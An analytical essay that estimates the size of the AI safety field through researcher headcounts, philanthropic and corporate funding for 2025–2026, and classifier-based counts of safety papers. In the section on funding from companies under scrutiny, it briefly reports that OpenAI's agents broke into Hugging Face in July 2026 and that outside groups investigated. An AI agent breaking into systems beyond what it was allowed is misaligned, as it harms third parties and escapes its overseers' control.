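Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that universities do a great deal of safety work that nobody counts. He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. Even if only a small share of their work was relevant to safety, it could match the work of the dedicated safety groups.

To find that share, Leech used a rough filter:

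relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes to capabilities.
- S is the share that goes to short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing kinds of systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that is also short-term safety work.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem of aligning very advanced AI.

Capabilities and safety overlap in robustness, because a system that fails on noisy input is both unsafe and not very good. After applying the filter, Leech discounted the remaining work by 80%, so five units of relevant academic work counted as one unit of work aimed directly at alignment. He left out industry, other disciplines and the university centres that already counted as alignment groups. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude as that of the dedicated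 groups, but warned readers not to trust his model's averages.

SL multiplies both terms of the estimate. If work on today's systems turns out to be useless for aligning much more advanced ones, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thought there was about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right. He thought it more likely that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems. He guessed that dedicated groups did around 70% of the work when weighted by value, which would mean a discount much larger than 80%. He also pointed out that Leech himself had listed nine useful academic ideas from about two decades, then named two from a single year of the dedicated groups' output that seemed more significant.

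Other replies show how little anyone knew about the right discount. One commenter thought that work on a relevant topic might be 10% less useful if the researcher didn't know about existential risk, but wouldn't have been too surprised if the figure were 98%.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that almost every cause gets indirect help, so counting it makes AI safety look worse than another cause only if safety gets more of it. Leech replied that the absolute amount still matters, because people planning safety work need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them. Reviewing his post later, he judged that its numbers were wrong but its argument was sound.

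The evidence since then mostly supports him on the headcount. Hilton made three estimates of technical FTEs and combined them. Two were based on lists of organisations and came to 196 and 267. The third used a version of Leech's method and came to 580, with a range of 125 to 1,848. One of the lists was McAleese's, so the agreement between Hilton and McAleese on about 400 for the whole field is weaker evidence than it looks.

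Most safety papers at the large conferences now have no detectable tie to a known safety organisation or funder. But nobody has settled how much those papers help with alignment, which is what Leech and Shlegeris really disagreed about.

University groups make up roughly 130 of McAleese's 604 technical FTEs, though only one of those groups is in China. The 130 includes 20 at the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which Leech had used as his example of academics who do relevant work without mentioning alignment.

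### How far academics could move the total

Suppose 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 7% is on short-term safety. Suppose also that a tenth of the capabilities work doubles as short-term safety work, and that a fifth of all short-term safety work helps with alignment. Leech's filter then gives

(0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (0.07 × 0.2) = 0.016 + 0.014 = 0.03

or 3%. Of 84,000 academics, that is the equivalent of 2,520 people. With Leech's 80% discount, they add 504 to the field, and McAleese's 1,100 becomes about 1,600.

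These inputs are invented, and other people would choose very different ones. The table shows the total for three relevant shares and four discounts, using 84,000 academics throughout.

| Discount on academic work | 1% relevant | 3% relevant | 10% relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,860 | 3,370 | 8,660 |
| 50% | 1,520 | 2,360 | 5,300 |
| 80% | 1,270 | 1,600 | 2,780 |
| 98% | 1,120 | 1,150 | 1,270 |

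The totals could be too high by up to about 130, because McAleese also counted some of these academics. They could also be too low, because the 84,000 figure dates from 2020.

Discounted totals measure useful effort rather than people. If 2.3% of the academics worked on relevant topics, the headcount would rise from 1,100 to 3,000, which would fit 80,000 Hours' "few thousand". With an 80% discount, 11% of them would have to work on those topics to reach the same total. So 80,000 Hours could be right about the number of people even if Shlegeris is right that most of the uncounted work does little for alignment.

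With logarithmic returns, the next researcher adds about a third as much value in a field of 3,370 people as in a field of 1,100. That difference lowers AI safety's score on 80,000 Hours' scale by about one point. Only a combination like the one at the top right of the table would lower it by nearly two.

### Comparisons with capabilities researchers

People usually show that 1,100 is a small number by comparing it with the number of people who make AI more capable. The capabilities count depends even more on definitions than the safety count does.

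*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the number of researchers at top AI companies on the order of 5,000. Its main evidence is Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, which lists 1,135 contributors. Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough detail to count their researchers, so the rest of the estimate is an allowance for them and for other companies. The estimate covers all researchers, including those who work on safety.

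The commentary also cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. In 2022, Todd put the number of capabilities researchers at more than 100,000. McAleese thought the number was far lower, because he would count only people who push the state of the art forward.

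| Comparison group | Size | People per technical safety FTE |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a frontier model | under 150 | under 0.25 |
| Researchers at top AI companies | about 5,000 | 8 |
| Academic computer scientists working on AI, 2020 | 84,000–103,000 | 140–170 |
| Todd's capabilities researchers, 2022 | over 100,000 | over 170 |
| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, 2025 | 8 million | 13,000 |

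All the ratios use McAleese's 600 technical FTEs, and none compares similar groups. He included those 600 people because they work on safety full-time, while Leech's academics include anyone in computer science who works on AI. The 5,000 work at a few companies, so the right comparison is those companies' safety staff. If Luan's 150 are the top capabilities researchers, the right comparison is the safety researchers whom someone would trust to lead a major project, but nobody has counted them.

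Job titles are a poor way to decide who counts as a safety or capabilities researcher. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) tries a better method on IT consultancies, which it considers a possible source of safety researchers. It estimates their machine-learning research staff from LinkedIn résumés, then uses a work trial lasting several days to check what the firms can do. A similar test for both safety and capabilities researchers would make the ratio between them much more meaningful, but also far more expensive to calculate.

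People also compare growth rates. A commenter on McAleese's 2025 analysis suggested that capabilities research was growing by 30–40% a year, faster than technical safety at 21%. The commenter cited the number of machine-learning papers, which had doubled about every two years, and OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees to 3,000. But paper counts don't measure the number of researchers, and OpenAI's employees include sales staff and lawyers. The 21% figure also excludes hiring by existing organisations. Capabilities research may well be growing faster, but these numbers can't establish it.

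### Comparisons with climate work and big science

Another commenter compared McAleese's total with 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in Britain and 16.2 million renewable-energy jobs worldwide, both for 2023. Those figures come from official statistics, but most of the jobs are not in research. People who install solar panels help to address climate change, but they are not climate researchers, just as electricians at data centres are not AI researchers.

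80,000 Hours instead uses a single charity, the Nature Conservancy, which it says has around 3,000–4,000 employees. The sources are weak, since one website gives 4,459 and another 3,000. The charity says it employs more than 1,000 scientists, which is a fairer comparison with McAleese's 600. One environmental charity may therefore have more scientists than all of technical AI safety, though not many times more.

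These counts don't show how many safety researchers there should be. A reader told Hilton it was unclear whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese later answered that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, based on projects such as the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion experiment, with about 2,000 engineers and scientists. He got the staffing figures from ChatGPT with web search, so they are rough.

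If 80,000 Hours is right about the size of the field, the field may already have reached that minimum. But the genome researchers knew what they had to sequence and could tell when they had finished, whereas alignment researchers don't yet agree on what a solution would look like. Someone replying to McAleese also argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

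## Counting the money

Philanthropy is the easiest part of safety funding to count, because many funders publish their grants or announce their plans. The total of $1.85 billion for 2026 comes from a bulletin on thirteen funders by Manifund, a platform where donors support public project proposals. Manifund last updated the bulletin on 1 November 2026. The same rows of the bulletin add up to about $566 million for 2025.

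| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation, which pools money from over a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
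| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

A threefold rise would make 2026 a remarkable year, but the true increase is probably slightly smaller, because two funders have no figure for 2025. One of them, Astralis, says it gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Manifund also runs a database called Trace, which lists safety grants going back to 2007, totaling $3.5 billion.

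### Problems with adding the rows

Some of the money appears twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) gave $2.77 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, so both funders' rows include it. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers and makes small grants, has a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund that has its own row. These overlaps have little effect on the total. Removing the rows for Manifund, BlueDot and the Long-Term Future Fund entirely would lower the 2026 total by $23 million, or just over 1%.

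Money that funders have announced but not yet granted is a bigger problem. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Across all its programmes, it had approved over $750 million by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page it later took down, and it has since said only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis had raised about $60 million of its $100 million by August.

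Other figures are best guesses. Manifund's $40 million figure for AISTOF comes from private communications, while the estimate in its own Trace database is $25 million. The $100 million figure for Macroscopic is the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

A more cautious total counts $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, $60 million for Astralis and $25 million for AISTOF, assumes that Longview and Macroscopic give no more than they did in 2025, and leaves out the three rows that might be duplicates. That total is about $1.44 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 total, so the rapid growth doesn't depend on the weakest figures.

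The rows also cover much more than research. Coefficient Giving's fieldbuilding grants pay for training programmes, events, media and shared offices. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme includes the effects of AI on young people. The investor Jaan Tallinn, who is paying for just over half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, wants to support liability laws and speed limits for AI, as well as AI tools for healthcare. Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, says Lightcone Commons funders decided to give it $275,000. Manifund doesn't separate research from other work in its rows, so $1.85 billion is best read as an upper limit on what these thirteen funders will give to research.

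Manifund leaves out some smaller funders, but adding the ones that publish figures wouldn't change the total much. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists $7.08 million in grants for 2025.

### Coefficient Giving's growth

More than half of the 2026 total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

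Much of this growth comes from very large grants. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which develops ways to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they are misaligned, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years, more than twice what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million, 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

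Epoch AI's data on computing power and benchmarks are useful to people who plan for AI risks, but also to investors. A strict count of alignment research would exclude these data.

Coefficient Giving is speeding up mainly because its staff think transformative AI may arrive within a few years and expect other donors to bring a lot of new money. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving argues that money they receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

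A grant commitment can cover several years of spending. If Coefficient Giving counts the Redwood and Epoch grants in full in 2026, they add about $138 million to its total for that year, but the two groups will spend only about $58 million of that per year. When a funder makes many multi-year grants for the first time, its commitments that year will rise much faster than its grantees' budgets.

This may also explain why Coefficient Giving's totals aren't quite consistent. Smith reported that it was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026. About half of that is for global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Adding over $1 billion for AI safety and more than $150 million for biosecurity brings the total above $2 billion, even without any money for farm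 animals. Either the $2 billion is a loose figure, or some of these totals are promises and others are payments.

Outsiders can't yet settle this from the public grants database. For 2026, Manifund found $287 million there in the two funds it counts, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August. The database didn't include the grants to Resolution, Redwood or Tsimerman's institute.

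### Governments and companies

Government spending is harder to add up, partly because governments share programmes with other funders. The UK's AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, which has over £27 million for independent alignment research and typically gives each project between £50,000 and £1 million. About £5.6 million of the fund comes from OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Adding the full £27 million to the philanthropic total would count the contributions from Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF twice.

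In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays for university research on how to interpret and control AI systems. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year, but Manifund gives no total for the programme. A full public total would also have to include the running costs of the government institutes. The £27 million, for example, excludes the salaries and computing of the AI Security Institute's own staff.

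Companies' spending on their own safety research is the largest unknown. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety. Neither company gives a figure in these announcements.

McAleese counted 90 safety staff at the four AI companies on his list. The companies would have to spend about $20 million per person to match the $1.85 billion from philanthropy. Salaries alone are unlikely to reach that level, but experiments on the largest models can be very expensive, and his count may be too low. Company spending could therefore add little to the philanthropic total or could exceed it.

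It is easier to find out what companies give to outside researchers. The chip-maker NVIDIA has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, though the computing probably costs NVIDIA less to provide. Mercor, which sells data for training AI, has set aside $5 million for safety research.

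### The comparison with capital spending

People who think safety is neglected often compare these sums with what technology companies spend on data centres. For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The four plans add up to as much as $740 billion:

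$740 billion ÷ $1.85 billion = 400

So these companies will spend about $400 on buildings and equipment for every dollar that the thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety. With the cautious total of $1.44 billion, the ratio is a little over 500. In 2025 it was about 720, based on the $410 billion reported in the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Safety philanthropy has therefore grown faster than the companies' capital spending, though from a tiny base.

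The ratio doesn't compare safety research with capabilities research, because most of the $740 billion isn't for research. Data centres run search engines and chatbots and store customers' files, and some of their chips will run safety experiments. Amazon's capital spending also covers warehouses. A data centre lasts for years, while most of a grant goes on salaries within a year or two. Capital spending also excludes the salaries of capabilities researchers, and the $1.85 billion excludes the companies' own safety teams.

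Suppose that a tenth of the capital spending supports capabilities research, and that companies themselves spend another $1 billion on safety. The ratio of capabilities to safety spending would then be $74 billion to $2.85 billion, or 26 to 1. Both assumptions are invented but not outlandish, and together they lower the ratio by a factor of 15. Safety still gets far less than capabilities in this example, but the ratio is too uncertain to use for setting a budget.

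Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how much money safety research should get. If Amazon halved its planned spending, the ratio would fall from 400 to about 340 with no increase in safety research. That might be good news if the cancelled data centres would have trained more dangerous models, but not if they would have stored photos.

### The expected wave of new giving

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that people and organisations with shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, calls the estimate "napkin math". It has three parts:

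- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. With the company valued at $850 billion, that stake was worth about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, so their pledge came to about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had set aside shares for charity, and the company adds to what they give. An earlier estimate put this at $20–40 billion when Anthropic was worth $350 billion. Ransohoff raised it to $60 billion, which she considered conservative.

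She then assumed that donors would spend 10% of the money each year, which gives $37 billion a year. American foundations usually pay out 5–9% a year. Donor-advised funds, accounts in which people set money aside for charity and decide later where it should go, pay out 20–25%. She calculated that the total would be closer to $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations doubled and donors spent 15%. She also noted that it could be lower if the companies did poorly, their share offerings were delayed, or donors were more cautious than she expected. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts a spending rate of around 10% as reasonable but warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests, because the total depends on the value of two volatile companies.

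Anthropic's share price has been volatile in its first weeks on the stock market. The company sold its shares at $83 and began trading on 19 November. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November. It closed at $126 on 4 December, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German investors' article.

The charitable money moves with that price. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources: a new company fund with 846.8 million shares; employees' pledges and the company's match, which TechCrunch valued at about $76 billion when a share cost $95; and the founders' pledge, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If the number of shares stays the same, the totals are:

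| Share price | Company fund | Employees and match | Founders' pledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low, 25 November) | $63 billion | $59 billion | $100 billion | about $220 billion |
| $83 (offering price) | $70 billion | $66 billion | $112 billion | about $250 billion |
| $126 (close, 4 December) | $107 billion | $101 billion | $170 billion | about $380 billion |

By early December, the Anthropic money alone was worth more on paper than Ransohoff's estimate for both companies. It had gained about $160 billion in nine days, more than 80 times what the thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

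Little of it can reach charities yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to keep most of theirs until November. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The company fund has no timetable for giving money away. The fund may grow, since the board can add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by half. TechCrunch reported that the first such increase would come at about $124.50 a share, and the price closed above that on 4 December. Anthropic hasn't yet explained how it will measure these increases.

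OpenAI is further from going public. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September its chief executive ruled out a 2026 listing, citing the work still to do on safety and alignment. A newer World Journal report, *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年*, which relays a Financial Times story, gives the new date as the first half of 2027. It says OpenAI is struggling to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at the lower valuation, but the report suggests investors have so far been reluctant to pay that price. The OpenAI Foundation can make grants before the listing and has already paid out nearly $200 million.

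None of these donors has said how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic says its fund might, for example, help workers displaced by AI, and it plans to keep safety research inside the company. The OpenAI Foundation also has large programmes in life sciences and civil society. Many employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. If donors spent Ransohoff's $37 billion a year, though, even 5% of it would give safety $1.85 billion, as much as the whole total for 2026. Each extra dollar would then do less good than it does now, other things being equal, and the field would need many more grantmakers and founders to use the money well.

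### Money from the companies under scrutiny

New donors could also make safety research dependent on the companies it is supposed to scrutinise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR to investigate. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. TNW argues that if the next such grants are funded by shares in AI companies, a fall in those shares would reduce the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew.

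The first half of that argument is sound, but the second depends on why the shares fall. If customers find AI less useful than they expected, companies may build fewer powerful systems, which could reduce the need for scrutiny. If a company is short of money but still racing its rivals, it may cut its own safety work first, and outside scrutiny would matter more.

The field lost one large source of money suddenly when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer of effective altruism, had made his fortune from FTX and was later sentenced to 25 years for fraud. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes a charity director who says effective altruists have since learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but AI safety still does so. Coefficient Giving's share of Manifund's total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026,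 but Dustin Moskovitz, who with his wife Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient Giving's money, is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and about $5 million of Lightcone Commons' first round.

Donors can also influence which questions researchers ask. Some campaigners fear that people who made their money at Anthropic will fund technical research but not groups that want to stop AI development. It is too early to tell, since they haven't yet donated most of that money. But donors could influence researchers without threatening anyone, because applicants can guess what a funder would rather not hear.

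Funders have tried several safeguards against conflicts of interest. When Coefficient Giving invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the outcome of the AI policies it funds. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally, KSL reports. They haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the arrangement works. Their original fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also trains AI models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

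Astralis is stricter. It refuses donations from governments, from the big AI developers and anyone who works for them, and from political parties that are involved in AI policy. No single donor dominates its funds. This is probably the clearest protection any of the funders offers, but it also rules out the largest source of new money, and Astralis accounts for only about 5% of the 2026 total.

Another approach is to let someone else choose the projects. OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project does not influence the selection process, which the AI Security Institute already had in place. That protects individual researchers from OpenAI's preferences, but OpenAI can still decide not to give again. Anthropic has promised that its fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving, which addresses a different problem. The company has separately given $40 million this year to Public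 First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards.

Longer grants may help more than any of these rules. An organisation with three years of funding can publish an unwelcome finding in the first year and still pay its staff in the second. It is also less exposed to a fall in share prices if its funder has already set the money aside in cash.

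## Counting the papers

Conferences and journals publish lists of their papers, so papers are easier to count than safety staff or company budgets. To estimate safety's share of AI research, researchers choose a collection of papers (the corpus), define safety, sort the papers by that definition and divide the number of safety papers by the total. Nobody can read a million abstracts, so a program usually sorts the papers, and it misclassifies some.

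The number of safety papers is more useful than their share of all AI papers for judging how crowded the field is, but the share better shows whether safety research is keeping up with the rest of AI.

### The 2% estimate

Probably the best-known figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). In April 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or about 2% of all AI research. The 2% is a loose figure, because a companion post, ETO's *The state of global AI research*, put the total for AI at about 1.2 million articles, and those rounded totals give 2.5%. It is also a six-year average, and safety's share nearly doubled over the period, as safety articles grew by 315% and AI articles by 121%.

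ETO's definition is broad enough to include research on how people and AI systems work together. But safety has to be an article's main subject, and unclear cases don't count. ETO also leaves out research agendas and statistical studies of AI research, such as its own.

Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* contrasted the result with the attention safety was getting. The contrast would have been sharper under a narrow definition of safety research, which 1.0% or less of papers at three large machine-learning conferences met in every year from 2019 to 2022.

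To build a classifier, ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles as safety or not based on their titles and abstracts, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules for guessing whether an article is about safety, most of them based on keywords or dates, and trained a model on the guesses. In a test, the staff had labelled as safety 73.1% of the articles that the model picked out, and the model found 79.8% of all the safety articles. A much better result seems unlikely, since trained people disagreed on a quarter of the articles they both labelled.

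ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and kept the estimate of 2%. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced the newest data in 2026. They cover 2019 to 2024 and imply about 56,000 safety articles. For the same years, ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the world total. That implies about 1.8 million AI articles worldwide and a safety share of about 3%, compared with 2.5% from the first pair of totals.

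In the newest data, safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles and 1.5% of Chinese ones. ETO covers only articles in English, but this excludes other Chinese AI research as well as safety research, so it may not explain the gap. The American share of the world's safety articles has fallen from 40% in the first release to 21%. Some of that fall may come from changes in how ETO matches authors with organisations.

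### Safety papers at three conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a much smaller corpus and a narrower definition of safety. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at the three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. Much of what ETO counts as safety would fall into the second or third class.

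| Year | Safety's share | Number of safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of conference papers rose 25-fold, and the number of safety papers rose even more, 111-fold, because the conferences also grew. Of the safety papers published since 2019, 43% appeared in 2026, even though that year's count doesn't yet include NeurIPS. People who formed their impression of the field in 2023 were looking at a literature about a tenth as large as it is now.

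The model also sorted the safety papers into 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting hostile inputs) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that may know more than their supervisors) | 164 | 7% |
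| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Seven other topics | 80 | 3% |

Two of the seven smallest topics are control, which aims to keep misaligned systems from doing damage and has nine papers, and biological risk, which has three. Such low counts may point to gaps, but they may also mean that people publish this work elsewhere.

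The study then searched the full text of the safety papers for ties to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It looked for their names on each paper's first page and in the acknowledgements, then used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or credit. The share of papers with such a tie fell from five of nine in 2019 to 16% in 2026 (150 of the 954 with available text). The study estimates that it missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17.5%. Some of the other 804 papers may also come from newer dedicated safety groups that are missing from the list.

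Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a tie. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Authors credit Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, in only 120 papers, or about 5% of the total. They credit the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in ten.

The post concludes that donors and field-builders should try to improve the quality and relevance of work by people already interested in safety, as well as add more people. That seems sensible if those researchers are open to influence. An academic with a salary and a publication record may have little reason to change topics for a funder, though a modest grant or a good collaborator could be enough for some.

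### A second count, at ten conferences

In Silva's November 2026 study, safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The 8.3% figure is higher mainly because it is for a later year. The two studies' results are very close in the years they both cover. Both put the share at 1.5% in 2023. For 2024, Silva's study gives 4.0% and the three-conference study gives 4.2%. For 2025, they give 6.4% and 6.1%.

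Silva's corpus adds AAAI, a general AI conference, along with three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. The ethics conferences published only 2.5% of the papers, so they make little difference to the safety share, which would still be 6.4% in 2025 without them.

The close agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because the studies overlap in both data and method. About 59% of Silva's papers come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the studies mostly count the same papers. Both also used DeepSeek models to classify papers from only their titles and abstracts, with similar definitions. If these models tend to misclassify a certain kind of abstract, both counts will be wrong in the same direction.

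Silva did more to check for errors. In a first pass, Silva kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, which gave 3,172 safety papers. In a second pass, Silva used the model with longer instructions to classify papers by how central safety was to them. Removing those where safety was only a side note left 2,182. The first count is 45% larger than the second, so the treatment of borderline papers greatly affects the total, but it affects the trend less because both counts rise in the same way.

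A model from a different family then repeated the work on a sample. Its decisions on whether to keep a paper matched 85% of those from the second pass. One of the study's authors reviewed the 34 disagreements and agreed with the original model's decision in 29 of them. The reviewer also found 18 mistakes among 30 disagreements from the first pass, all of them papers the original model had kept but should have dropped. Some of these papers used "bias" in the statistical sense.

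Changing the definition has a larger effect than any of these errors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* searched 102,329 papers for 216 safety and ethics keywords, had a language model check the 11,831 matches, and kept 6,442. Its definition of safety includes robustness and explainability. Silva compared the labels on 4,317 papers that both studies had classified. Silva's first pass gave the same label to 81% of the papers that *Mind the Gap!* classed as ethics, but to only 27% of those it classed as safety. It put most of the other 73% in reliability or general machine learning. In this comparison, at least, researchers agreed fairly well on what counts as ethics research but not on what counts as safety research.

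### Research into racial harm

Silva examined whether research into racial harm had grown alongside safety research, and found that it grew only as fast as ethics research in general. The corpus contains 254 papers that focus on race, and 55% of them appeared at the three ethics conferences. Silva found 77 papers whose abstracts name Black or African-diaspora communities, all of them in the ethics class. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset.

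Part of this result follows from the definition, which puts most papers on social bias in language models in the ethics class. Silva therefore also checked which words each abstract used to describe racial harm, regardless of the paper's class. Only three of the 254 papers described it in terms of safety. Several studies found that methods for removing or detecting toxic language, which are safety measures, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but even these studies presented the harm as an ethics problem.

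Silva thinks these results support the objection that the narrow definition ranks some people's injuries above others'. The abstracts' wording is good evidence that the two fields describe harm differently, but safety papers may leave out race partly because they seldom mention people at all. Only 11% of them refer to harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Safety papers seldom deal directly with catastrophe either. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk together account for just 28 of them.

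Whatever the reason, someone who looks for neglected topics only among narrowly defined safety papers won't find research into racial harm, which makes up less than 0.4% of Silva's corpus.

### Correcting for misclassified papers

A classifier can miss papers that are about safety, and it can count papers that aren't. If p is the true share of safety papers, then

observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

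Sensitivity is the fraction of safety papers that the classifier finds. The false positive rate is the fraction of all other papers that it wrongly counts as safety. Rearranging gives

p = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The three-conference study doesn't report either error rate, so suppose its sensitivity is 80%, about the same as in ETO's test. The observed share in 2026 is 8.3%. With a false positive rate of 0.3%,

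p = (0.083 − 0.003) ÷ (0.80 − 0.003) = 10.0%

With a false positive rate of 3%,

p = (0.083 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 6.9%

Because the rate applies to a very large number of papers, 3% would mean that the classifier wrongly counted more than 300 papers in 2026, about a third of its total. If the classifier found only 60% of the safety papers, the two estimates would rise to 13.4% and 9.3%.

The 2019 results limit how high the false positive rate could be. At 3%, the classifier would have wrongly counted about 80 of that year's 2,701 papers, but it counted only nine in total. Even if all nine were mistakes, the rate would be 0.33%. Nine is a small number, so the true rate could be somewhat higher, but a rate much above 0.6% would rarely produce so few. If the rate hasn't changed since, safety's true share in 2026 can't be much below 8%, and it is probably higher because the classifier will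 have missed some papers.

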